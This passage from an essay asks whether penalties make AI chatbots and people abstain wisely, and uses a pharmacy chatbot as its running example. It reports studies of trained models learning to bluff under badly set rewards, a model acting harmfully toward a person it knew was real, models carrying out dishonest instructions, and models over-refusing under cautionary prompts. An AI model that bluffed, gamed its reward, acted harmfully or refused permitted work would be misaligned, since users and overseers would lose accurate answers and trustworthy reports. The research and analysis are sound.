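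The models and questions also differed. Kalai and colleagues used leading reasoning models from four companies, while more than half of the RiskEval models were smaller or cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3 Flash. SimpleQA tests whether a model remembers a fact. Many of the RiskEval questions need several steps of reasoning, and a model that has reasoned its way to an answer may be less likely to withhold it. RiskEval also used only 128 questions per penalty for two of its three sets, so it could have missed a small rise in abstention.

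In all the studies, models answer far too often when mistakes are heavily penalized, and this is the finding that matters most to the pharmacy. The studies differ on whether stating the penalty helps a little or hardly at all.

A later experiment suggests that wording can matter more than the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, published in November 2026, Moon tested the Kalai rule on twelve versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by less than one point with it.

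On an average of 13.5% of the questions, models also declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. This makes no sense under the rule, because a stricter threshold requires more confidence.

To test whether the models simply couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still had very little effect on the twelve models' decisions. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did apply it in this exercise. But when they answered questions normally, with "I abstain" as an option, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points. Evidently, a model that can apply the threshold when given the probability won't necessarily apply it without that help.

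The stronger models in the Kalai test did respond to the number, so this ability may improve with scale. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more when given the probability. But even large models can abstain too often. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was more than 10% sure of.

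None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may follow a stated penalty better. If a pharmacy chain used one of the tested models and wrote "a wrong dose loses 9 points" into its chatbot's instructions, it could not assume that the chatbot would abstain when its confidence was too low to justify the risk. It would be safer to check the model's confidence against real outcomes, then use separate code to withhold answers that fall below the confidence threshold.

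### Threats, tips and warnings

Some users try to motivate a model as they would a person, by promising a tip or describing something terrible that will follow a mistake. In a 2025 report from the Wharton School, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tried tips and threats on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that, in general, neither significantly changed accuracy. This is little evidence about abstention, because a model could become more willing to decline without answering more accurately.

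One abstention prompt in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions that come with images, warns that the person asking will be "imprisoned and fined" if the model makes mistakes. The same prompt tells the model to say "I Don't Know" if it is unsure. A rise in abstention under this prompt wouldn't show that the threat had worked, because the instruction alone could have caused it. Moon got a rise of 71 points from a single neutral line about the format of the reply. To measure the effect of the threat, researchers would have to compare this prompt with one that keeps the instruction but omits the threat.

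*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) separates tone from content more cleanly. It tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In seven cases, the agent learned of a legal order to preserve evidence, through either an explicit warning or a plain description of the same facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in every case after the warning and in none after the description. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the description, and Gemini 3 Flash held back 43% and 14% of the time. With so few cases, only the DeepSeek difference is statistically significant, and the effect did not consistently reappear in a second setting.

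In a larger set of 51 cases, a prompt that put caution first raised Gemini 3 Flash's over-abstention rate from 10% to 86%. So frightening language can make a model refuse more, but much of the extra refusal may be in cases that don't call for it.

Telling a model a plain fact about the consequences of its actions can also fail to make it more careful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that it had replayed a test in which a model had behaved harmfully, and that telling the model its target was a real person did not lower its rate of harmful action. A person who learned this would usually think of the victim or the police. The pharmacy chain would want its chatbot to respond to the fact that the patient weighs nine kilos, whether or not the parent writes "URGENT" above it, but these results give the chain little reason to expect that.

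### Penalties applied in training

A penalty applied in training works even if the model never understands it, so the developer's choice of points implies a confidence threshold for answering, even if nobody thinks of it as one. The training method TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these scores fix the threshold at 50% for every question. That is far too low for questions about children's medicine, though higher than necessary for a pub quiz.

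Penalties applied in training can change how often a model abstains, but it is harder to make it abstain on the right questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. Before this training, it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. They rewarded correct answers, gave a fixed reward for "I don't know", and gave no reward for wrong answers. At that accuracy, answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining as long as the reward for "I don't know" is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer.

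The results broadly matched this prediction. When the reward for "I don't know" was too high, the model answered no more than a fifth of new problems, although it had been able to solve most of them. Ideally, it would have declined only the 30% or so that it was going to get wrong. This is difficult to achieve partly because training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others, so learning to abstain on hard problems can make it abstain on easy ones.

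The same researchers showed how a badly chosen reward can teach a model to bluff. They asked models whether short computer programs were correct. A model could answer "correct", which earned a fixed reward that nobody checked, or "buggy" with an input meant to make the program fail, which earned a reward only if the program did fail. When the reward for finding bugs was too small, models learned to call buggy programs correct. When it was three times the break-even amount, the two models they tested called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who makes the penalty for missed bugs as large as possible can therefore end up with a system that raises many false alarms.

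In a similar task with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards that were equal on average at the start. One depended on whether the model's proof was valid, and the other was set by lottery. When the reward was slightly too low, some models rewarded for valid proofs recovered, because their proofs improved and began to receive higher rewards. Every model rewarded by lottery ended up bluffing. This resembles the economic analysis of liability, in which the threat of damages makes a firm more careful only if taking care changes how much it expects to pay. In one version of the puzzles, the bluffing was not due to ignorance, since the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity.

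A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to check its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Training the model itself with penalties for wrong answers gave no consistent improvement, though each training run used only 504 questions. The separate checker did better. Compared with a filter based on the model's confidence, it raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, which it had not trained on, the system still scored worse than one that never answers.

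Moon tried to train a model to adjust to whatever threshold was given in the prompt. The first attempt used thresholds of 50% and 90%. When the prompt gave a threshold of 30%, the model answered only 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A second attempt with four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

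Then Moon added one harmless-looking line asking for a reply of only a few words, and the model went back to answering 93% of questions. A pharmacy chain might well add such a line because customers on their phones want short answers, without knowing that it had switched off the developer's safety training. This is a practical argument for making the operator test the finished chatbot, even when the developer has already tested the model.

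Training may be better at giving a model one fixed level of caution than at making its caution adjustable. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models for different penalties, and at high penalties these models did better than a threshold applied from outside. A single model trained to adjust to the stated penalty responded only weakly to it. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example, whose best threshold was 90% by day and 50% at midnight, might therefore use two models, or one model and code that sets the threshold by the time of day.

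Most of these experiments used small models and little training. Developers use far larger models and far more training, so their finished products are a better guide to what training can achieve.

### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

A benchmarking firm's test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures how much models know and how often they guess, with questions on subjects including health, law, business and software. It reports three measures:

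- *accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right;
- *net score* rewards right answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals, so it runs from −100 to 100;
- *hallucination rate* is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. It is easy to mistake for the percentage of answers that are wrong. Three invented models, each given 100 questions, show how the measures can differ.

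| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60 | 100% | −100 |
| Moderate | 75 | 10 | 15 | 75% | 65 | 40% | −15 |
| Cautious | 50 | 2 | 48 | 50% | 48 | 4% | 32 |

Each model leads on one of the three measures. With a penalty of 9, the pharmacy's daytime figure, only the cautious model does better than it would by always abstaining.

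In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the real table on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). These figures imply that it gets about 12 questions in a hundred wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21 questions it doesn't get right that it answers incorrectly, is therefore somewhat more than half. The rate is about 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. So the most accurate model is still much more likely than Gemini 4 Argon to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

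A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that got 10 of 100 questions right, got 7 wrong and declined the other 83 would also have a rate of about 8%, but it would be useless for most purposes.

Net score uses a penalty of 1, so it suits tasks where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. If the penalty were 9 and Fable answered the same questions, it would lose 108 points for its 12 wrong answers and gain only 79 for its right ones. The test doesn't vary the penalty, so it can't show whether Fable would abstain more often if told the stakes. But the results do show that a leading developer can now produce a model that rarely bluffs, and that this didn't require a court to punish the model.

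The operator can also use penalties when choosing which product to buy. In one study, do Rosario and colleagues gave three commercial chatbots the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions. A product built on Gemini had the highest accuracy, at 96.8%, against 94.8% for one from OpenAI. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 4, which was not included in the products' instructions, the OpenAI product scored highest at 0.86 and the Gemini-based product came second at 0.79, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

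Much of that gap came from 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. The researchers counted any answer to these as wrong, even a true one, because the chatbot was supposed to rely on the documents. The Gemini product answered them 98% of the time and the OpenAI product 22%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes the third product. That product declined most often and came last on the penalised score, so the result doesn't favour their employer. A pharmacy chain could run a similar comparison with its own questions and penalty before signing a contract.

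### What scoring can do without a sanction

Kalai and colleagues report SimpleQA results for two of OpenAI's smaller models. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. But it shows that a company can make a model that abstains far more often without giving it anything to lose. This supports Masley's argument that correcting a machine can replace punishing it.

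InfoQ (2025) reports an objection from a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum. A model that says "I don't know" more than half the time may be honest, but "Nobody would use something that did that". The later results from Kalai and colleagues partly answer this. When they told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. So its caution hadn't cost it any knowledge, and a user who wanted a guess could ask for one. (It also got 76.7% wrong, which is what asking for guesses on very hard questions produces.)

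The objection is stronger as a point about business. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and a model would decline fewer everyday questions, but customers notice a refusal immediately and may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. o4-mini also beats GPT-5-mini by more than four points on ordinary accuracy, the measure most leaderboards use, so a company that releases the more careful model looks worse. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores higher, at −0.05 compared with −0.56 for o4-mini.

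Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the main tests instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination, which developers can ignore. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, so they know what companies pay attention to. Under their proposal, a developer could raise its ranking by making its models more careful. The incentive would act on the people who choose how to train the model and which version to release, who, unlike the model, can lose customers, bonuses and reputations.

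## Experiments on people: does being accountable make them more careful?

Premise 4 is a claim about people, and psychologists have tested it since at least the 1980s. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to explain their decisions to somebody afterwards, and tell the others that nobody will ask. The first group expects somebody to judge their explanations, but usually risks only some embarrassment. A manager who could lose her job over the pharmacy chatbot has far more at stake, which might make her more careful than the participants, or more defensive.

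### Which kinds of accountability improve judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn before forming an opinion that they will have to answer for a decision, don't know the views of the people they will answer to, and expect questions about how they decided, not just about the result. It also helps if those people are well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Even then, thinking harder doesn't always improve people's judgement.

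Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, show why these conditions matter. They asked participants for their views on controversial political issues. Those who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards them, which takes little effort. Those who didn't know considered more sides of the issue, as if preparing for objections from any direction. Those who had already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

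Suppose the pharmacy manager has to present her plans for the chatbot to a safety committee. If she doesn't know what the members think, she has a reason to look for weaknesses before they do. If she knows they want to cut staff costs, she may look for arguments that the chatbot is safe enough. If they only question her after the child has gone to hospital, she will probably defend the launch. Before the launch, the threat of a lawsuit resembles the first case, because the chain can't know what a jury will think. By the time of the trial, it resembles the last case. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for decisions made before an accident than for what a company learns from one.

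In some experiments, accountability improved the skills people need to abstain well. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which accountable people were better calibrated and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other studies they cite, accountable people put more money into failing projects or avoided risk indiscriminately.

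One harmful effect of accountability comes from trying too hard. When people receive irrelevant details along with useful evidence, they tend to make weaker predictions than the useful evidence justifies. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable people did this more. A pharmacist working out a dose from a child's weight should ignore the parent's remark that the child plays football, but one who expects questions later may feel she should take everything into account.

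Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen therefore suspected that having to justify a judgement helps only when the task requires people to weigh and combine all the information. They tested one such task and one in which recalling similar past cases worked better. Having to justify their judgements did not change people's accuracy or approach in either task.

### Checking a machine's advice

At night, the pharmacist's main job may be to approve or reject the chatbot's suggestions. Psychologists studied a similar job in aviation long before chatbots existed. They use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

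*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to steer with a joystick, watch four gauges and follow their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. The students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and all but one followed it at least once.

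The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so overestimating it can't explain these mistakes. The aid also helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those who didn't. The same pattern could occur in a pharmacy, with fewer errors in total but more of the errors that a person would have caught by looking.

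Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar simulation to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who had to answer for another part of the task or for nothing. This is good evidence for premise 4, but it also shows that the effect depends on what people have to answer for. For example, a pharmacist who has to answer to her manager only for how quickly she clears the queue has no added reason to check the doses.

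In *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, professional pilots flew simulated flights in modern cockpits, and imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This comparison was post hoc, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

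The experiment may also have added very little to the accountability these pilots already had, because airline pilots answer to an employer and a licensing authority every working day, whereas a student in a psychology experiment normally answers to nobody for how well she watches a gauge. If so, another sanction would affect a licensed pharmacist, who is also already accountable, less than the student results suggest.

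*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) gave 40 people a task to do jointly with an AI system and found that accountability made them share more resources. This is evidence about how people cooperate with an AI system, not about whether they catch its mistakes.

Accountability may even push professionals to defer to AI. In a mock-jury study published in NEJM AI (2025), Bernstein and colleagues told more than 1,300 American adults about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, about 73% of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Jurors who knew how often the AI raised false alarms placed less blame on a radiologist who had overruled it.

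The study measured the judgements of people who read a short description, without a trial or a discussion among jurors. It didn't measure what radiologists do. But a radiologist who learned of the results would have an obvious reason to agree whenever the AI flags something. If she overrules it and is wrong, the record shows that the AI flagged what she dismissed. If she goes along with a false alarm, the patient gets an unnecessary scan and probably doesn't sue. She may then stop using her own judgement when the AI flags something, even though the hospital employs her to use it in those cases.

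Luan and colleagues' model predicted that liability for following a bad recommendation would make doctors consult the tool less. The jury study concerns liability for ignoring a good recommendation. A doctor who fears both has a reason to avoid consulting the tool, but to follow its recommendation after consulting it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise the related possibility that managers consider how much the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice. In all these cases, the professional chooses what will be easiest to defend, which is only sometimes the most accurate answer.

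### Does accountability produce wise abstention?

*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) is the closest test of the claim that accountable people abstain. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The researchers varied how many people the drug was likely to help and harm, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their decisions.

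Everyone was more willing to accept a drug with greater benefits and smaller risks. But participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to somebody else, even though the drug would save many more people than it killed. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they weren't avoiding the decision out of laziness.

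So accountability does lead people to abstain, as premise 4 predicts. Whether abstaining is wise depends on what the delay achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug would save 500 people a year and kill 100. Waiting a year would then mean a net loss of 400 lives. If the extra year of trials showed doctors how to avoid half the deaths the drug causes, it would save 50 lives in each later year and take eight years to make up for the delay. Even this calculation overstates the benefit of waiting, since researchers can often keep studying a drug after approval. Passing the decision to someone else makes sense only if that person knows more or decides better, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

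Participants also judged the same drug differently depending on whether it was already on sale, though it should be equally acceptable either way if lives saved and lost are what matter. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the difference to two tendencies that reinforce each other: people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and accountable people want to avoid blame. The families of people killed by a new drug can blame the official who approved it, while the families of patients who die without it usually can't show that it would have saved them.

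There is a moral case for the participants' caution, since someone might think that approving a drug that kills 100 people is worse than failing to save 500. Tetlock and Boettger accept that a choice can look irrational in one ethical framework and reasonable in another. Tetlock (2000), in *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, found that managers disagree along similar lines about how to handle accountability. Conservative managers who disliked ambiguity tended to praise people who set clear rules and took decisive stands, and to be sceptical of more complicated strategies. But this moral case doesn't fully explain the participants' choices, since an official who leaves a dangerous drug on sale has also made a decision that kills people.

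The pharmacy chain is in a similar position before it launches the chatbot. An executive who expects to answer for the decision can picture a child getting the wrong dose, but she will probably never hear from parents who had nobody to ask at midnight. The experiment suggests that she may delay the launch even if the chatbot would prevent more harm than it caused. Decision theory predicts this over-abstention when an operator is penalized for errors but not for refusals. After the launch, the same reluctance to change things might lead her to keep the chatbot running, because withdrawing it would then be the change.

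### Delegating to a machine

Premise 4 also assumes that an operator who uses a machine feels as responsible for the results as one who does the work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. In one task, participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest.

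Other participants had a machine do the reporting. Some gave it explicit rules, while others picked examples for it to learn from or set a goal between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. People sought more cheating when they could get it through the examples or the goal than when they had to write explicit rules. Of those who set a goal, only about 12% to 16% stayed honest. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that these effects held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

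Someone who moves a slider towards "profit" never has to tell a lie or order one. The pharmacy manager could similarly tell the developer to "resolve as many questions as possible without a pharmacist". She may well get guesses about children's medicine, even though she hasn't asked for them.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for a language model or for another person. People did not consistently request more cheating from machines than from humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so current models may refuse more often. Still, a company that replaces employees with a model loses people who might have refused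 a bad order, and it can't assume the model will refuse.

The participants who cheated faced no penalty, so these results don't show that sanctions fail. They do suggest that a court or regulator should ask about the manager's choice of goal as well as her explicit instructions to the chatbot. If she is liable only for the instructions, a vague goal protects her, and she has a reason to think about the goal's effects only if she is liable for choosing it.

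### From individuals to firms

Most of these experiments tested individuals, and many used students. A company has lawyers, records and several layers of management, so it can respond to a threat in ways a student can't, such as paying for a thousand test questions before launch. It can also shift responsibility to others. Tetlock describes administrators who tell people with a grievance that another agency is reviewing the policy. In the pharmacy case, the chain could refer the family to the developer, which could refer them back to the chain's instructions.

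*Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment that comes closer to ordinary business than most of this research. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Staff who had to answer for their choices sometimes emphasised the information most acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate. Accountability also made them more confident, whether or not they were right. If the same thing happened at the pharmacy chain, the threat of questions from the board could lead staff to write a more confident safety report without making the chatbot any safer.

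It also matters whether a firm holds its own staff accountable for their results (*outcome accountability*) or for how they reached their decisions (*process accountability*). Strict liability is roughly a form of outcome accountability, while negligence adds a test of the process.

In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour asking people about their process, partly because people who answer only for results may become defensive about things they couldn't control. Results are also easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers describe a bonus scheme at the food company H. J. Heinz that paid division managers only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. Tetlock and Mellers also suggest that managers of intelligence analysts could raise the analysts'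 accuracy scores by having them make more easy predictions. Similarly, a chatbot team judged on its percentage of wrong answers could lower that percentage by adding thousands of easy questions about opening hours.

But Tetlock and Mellers warn that under process accountability, people may put their effort into convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, and reviewers may go easy on each other. A pharmacy chain could complete every item on its safety checklist without finding out how often its chatbot gets a child's dose wrong. Tetlock and Mellers think a mixture of process and outcome accountability is worth exploring. For the pharmacy, that might mean checking both how staff tested the chatbot and how well it answered a random sample of real questions that somebody outside the team chose and marked.

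### Rewards instead of sanctions

Bovens's definition requires consequences for the actor, and these can be good as well as bad. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues think research on AI has concentrated too much on punishment (*Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, 2024). They want developers to take steps nobody has demanded, such as writing down the reasons for their decisions in case someone asks later.

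Nguyen and colleagues use *self-determination theory*, the psychological theory that people enjoy an activity more for its own sake when it makes them feel competent and free to choose. They predict that threats will undermine both feelings, so developers will do little more than the rules require. Rewards should strengthen both, as long as they don't feel like more pressure. For example, an engineer praised for reporting a fault in the chatbot may look for others.

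The researchers plan to test these predictions by giving AI developers imaginary scenarios with and without rewards and sanctions. If the predictions are right, the equivalence that Kalai and colleagues found between rewarding abstention and penalising errors doesn't carry over to people. The same gap in pay could affect a person differently depending on whether it came as a bonus or a fine.

The reward Nguyen and colleagues find most promising is the *bug bounty*, a payment to anyone who finds and reports a fault. Software companies have long used bounties for security flaws, and X, formerly Twitter, has offered them for bias in an algorithm. Outsiders can claim bounties, which is an advantage that doesn't depend on the psychology of the pharmacy chain's own engineers. If the chain paid $500 for every wrong dose someone could get from a test version of the chatbot, people with no reason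 to protect the launch would look for these errors.

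## Observation: what liability has done in medicine, law, driving and insurance

Most participants in these experiments risked only some embarrassment. Doctors, lawyers and drivers can lose their savings, their licences and sometimes their freedom, so their records are a better guide to whether serious penalties change conduct as premise 4 predicts. But it is hard to find a comparison group, because nearly everyone in these fields is liable all the time and the few people who aren't usually differ in other ways too.

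### Medicine: extra tests and refused patients

A doctor who fears a lawsuit can practice what researchers call *defensive medicine*, by ordering a scan that the patient probably doesn't need or by turning away a patient who might die on the operating table.

During the 1980s, some US states limited what patients could recover in malpractice suits and others didn't. In a 1996 study, the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in the two groups of states. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered hospital spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, and deaths and serious complications hardly changed.

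States don't pass such laws at random, though, and a state worried about medical costs may also be cutting them in other ways. Later studies of state reforms have reached conflicting results, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*. A cap on damages is also a weak test of liability's effect, because the doctor can still end up in court.

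The US military provides a sharper contrast. During the years studied, active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice. Their families could, and so could anyone the military sent to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate how doctors behave when patients cannot sue. They had the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the paper.

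Base hospitals might be cheaper for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so the researchers also looked at patients who could sue in both places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating a soldier costs $900 on the base and $1,000 off it, while treating a family member costs $950 on the base and $1,000 off it. The base is 10% cheaper for soldiers but only 5% cheaper for families. The shared 5% is due to the base itself, and the other 5% is the estimated effect of soldiers not being able to sue. As a second check, the researchers used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many soldiers to places where they could sue.

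Both methods gave about the same results. Patients who couldn't sue received around 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive", and NBER gives two reasons for caution about applying it elsewhere. Military doctors are more often on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

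This is good evidence that liability changes what professionals do, but much weaker evidence that it prevents harm, since the additional care made no measurable difference to patients. However, few healthy young soldiers die in hospital whether or not their doctors can be sued, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The doctors who were immune from lawsuits also still had licences, superiors and consciences, so the study measures only what lawsuits add to other kinds of accountability. That may be much less than accountability as a whole achieves.

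The two kinds of defensive medicine harm different patients. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a research review, calls extra tests and referrals *assurance* and says that they usually don't harm patients. That is hard to reconcile with its own list, which includes unnecessary invasive procedures. *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands* adds that CT scans expose patients to radiation. Still, patients who get an unnecessary scan do see a doctor. The other kind, *avoidance*, means refusing to perform risky procedures or treat risky patients, and the review classes it as harmful.

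In the pharmacy, a chatbot practicing assurance would pass the parent to a pharmacist, who would repeat what the label says. The chain would pay for a few minutes of staff time, and the child would get the right dose. A chatbot practicing avoidance would refuse all questions about children. Avoidance in medicine is the counterpart of over-abstention, because the patients doctors most want to avoid are often the ones who most need treatment.

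Evidence on avoidance is poorer than evidence on tests, because hospitals have no billing records for operations that nobody performed. The Dutch paper cites an extreme case from Chester County, Pennsylvania, where at least two patients died during an hour-long ambulance journey to the next county. A nearer hospital had no neurotrauma surgeons, which the paper attributes to the local legal climate. But surgeons can be scarce for many reasons, and two deaths don't show how often this happens.

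Surveys suggest that avoidance is common. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* surveyed 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, and found that 82.1% reported avoiding high-risk procedures and 80.0% high-risk patients. The figures don't show how many of those decisions were wrong. A surgeon who rightly sends a difficult case to a more experienced colleague might report avoiding a high-risk procedure. The survey also covered violence at work, and some of the avoidance may come from fear of patients' relatives more than fear of a court.

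Avoidance also makes the military result harder to interpret, because extra tests raise spending while refused operations lower it. A 5% difference in total spending could therefore hide larger changes in both directions. The 22% difference in testing is more informative because it measures one kind of behaviour. According to premise 4, people who face sanctions will abstain when unsure, and doctors apparently do hold back more. But a doctor chooses the defensive option because it is easy to justify in court, and these studies don't show that the patients doctors turn away are the ones better off without the operation.

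### Law: sanctions for invented citations

Since 2023, courts have penalised people who file documents citing cases an AI system made up. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a brief is the operator in the sense used here, because she chooses the tool, signs the result and is responsible for it. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires her legal arguments to have a basis in law, and lets the judge sanction her if they don't.

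In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in June 2023, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on invented cases. Newspapers covered the case widely, and any lawyer who read about it knew that chatbots invent cases and that judges punish people who cite them. If premise 4 holds for lawyers, they should have started checking the cases that chatbots gave them.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has been counting the cases since April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

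Most entries don't involve a heavy penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers.

| American entries involving lawyers, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries | 587 |
| From 2023 | 4 |
| From 2024 | 14 |
| From 2025 | 207 |
| From 2026, up to 12 October | 361 |
| With a sum of money above $1 | 158 |
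| With a professional sanction | 116 |

The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal costs, and the orders tend to be larger. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) collected federal cases in which fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, while one award of legal costs came to $85,567.75.

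Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. Deterrence is supposed to depend on how certain, severe and swift the punishment is, and Rule 11 is weak on all three. Judges disagree about whether a lawyer must have acted in bad faith. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing, and can't pursue sanctions if she does. A careless lawyer can therefore file first and correct the brief only if somebody complains.

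A $3,000 fine might not be enough to make a lawyer check her citations. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes three hours that she could otherwise bill at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in five contains an invented case, and the court notices half of these, skipping the check saves her $900 and costs her an average of $300 in fines. The fine would have to be at least $9,000 for checking to be worth the lost billing. But an embarrassing court order that names her may cost her far more than that in lost clients.

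The number of cases could rise even if sanctions were working well, because far more people now use AI. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms were using it at work. Suppose that 1,000 lawyers used a chatbot in one year and 2% of them cited an invented case in a filing. If 10,000 used it the next year and sanctions had cut the rate to 0.5%, the count would still rise from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the real rates, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The count also rises because judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting fakes and more people send examples to Charlotin.

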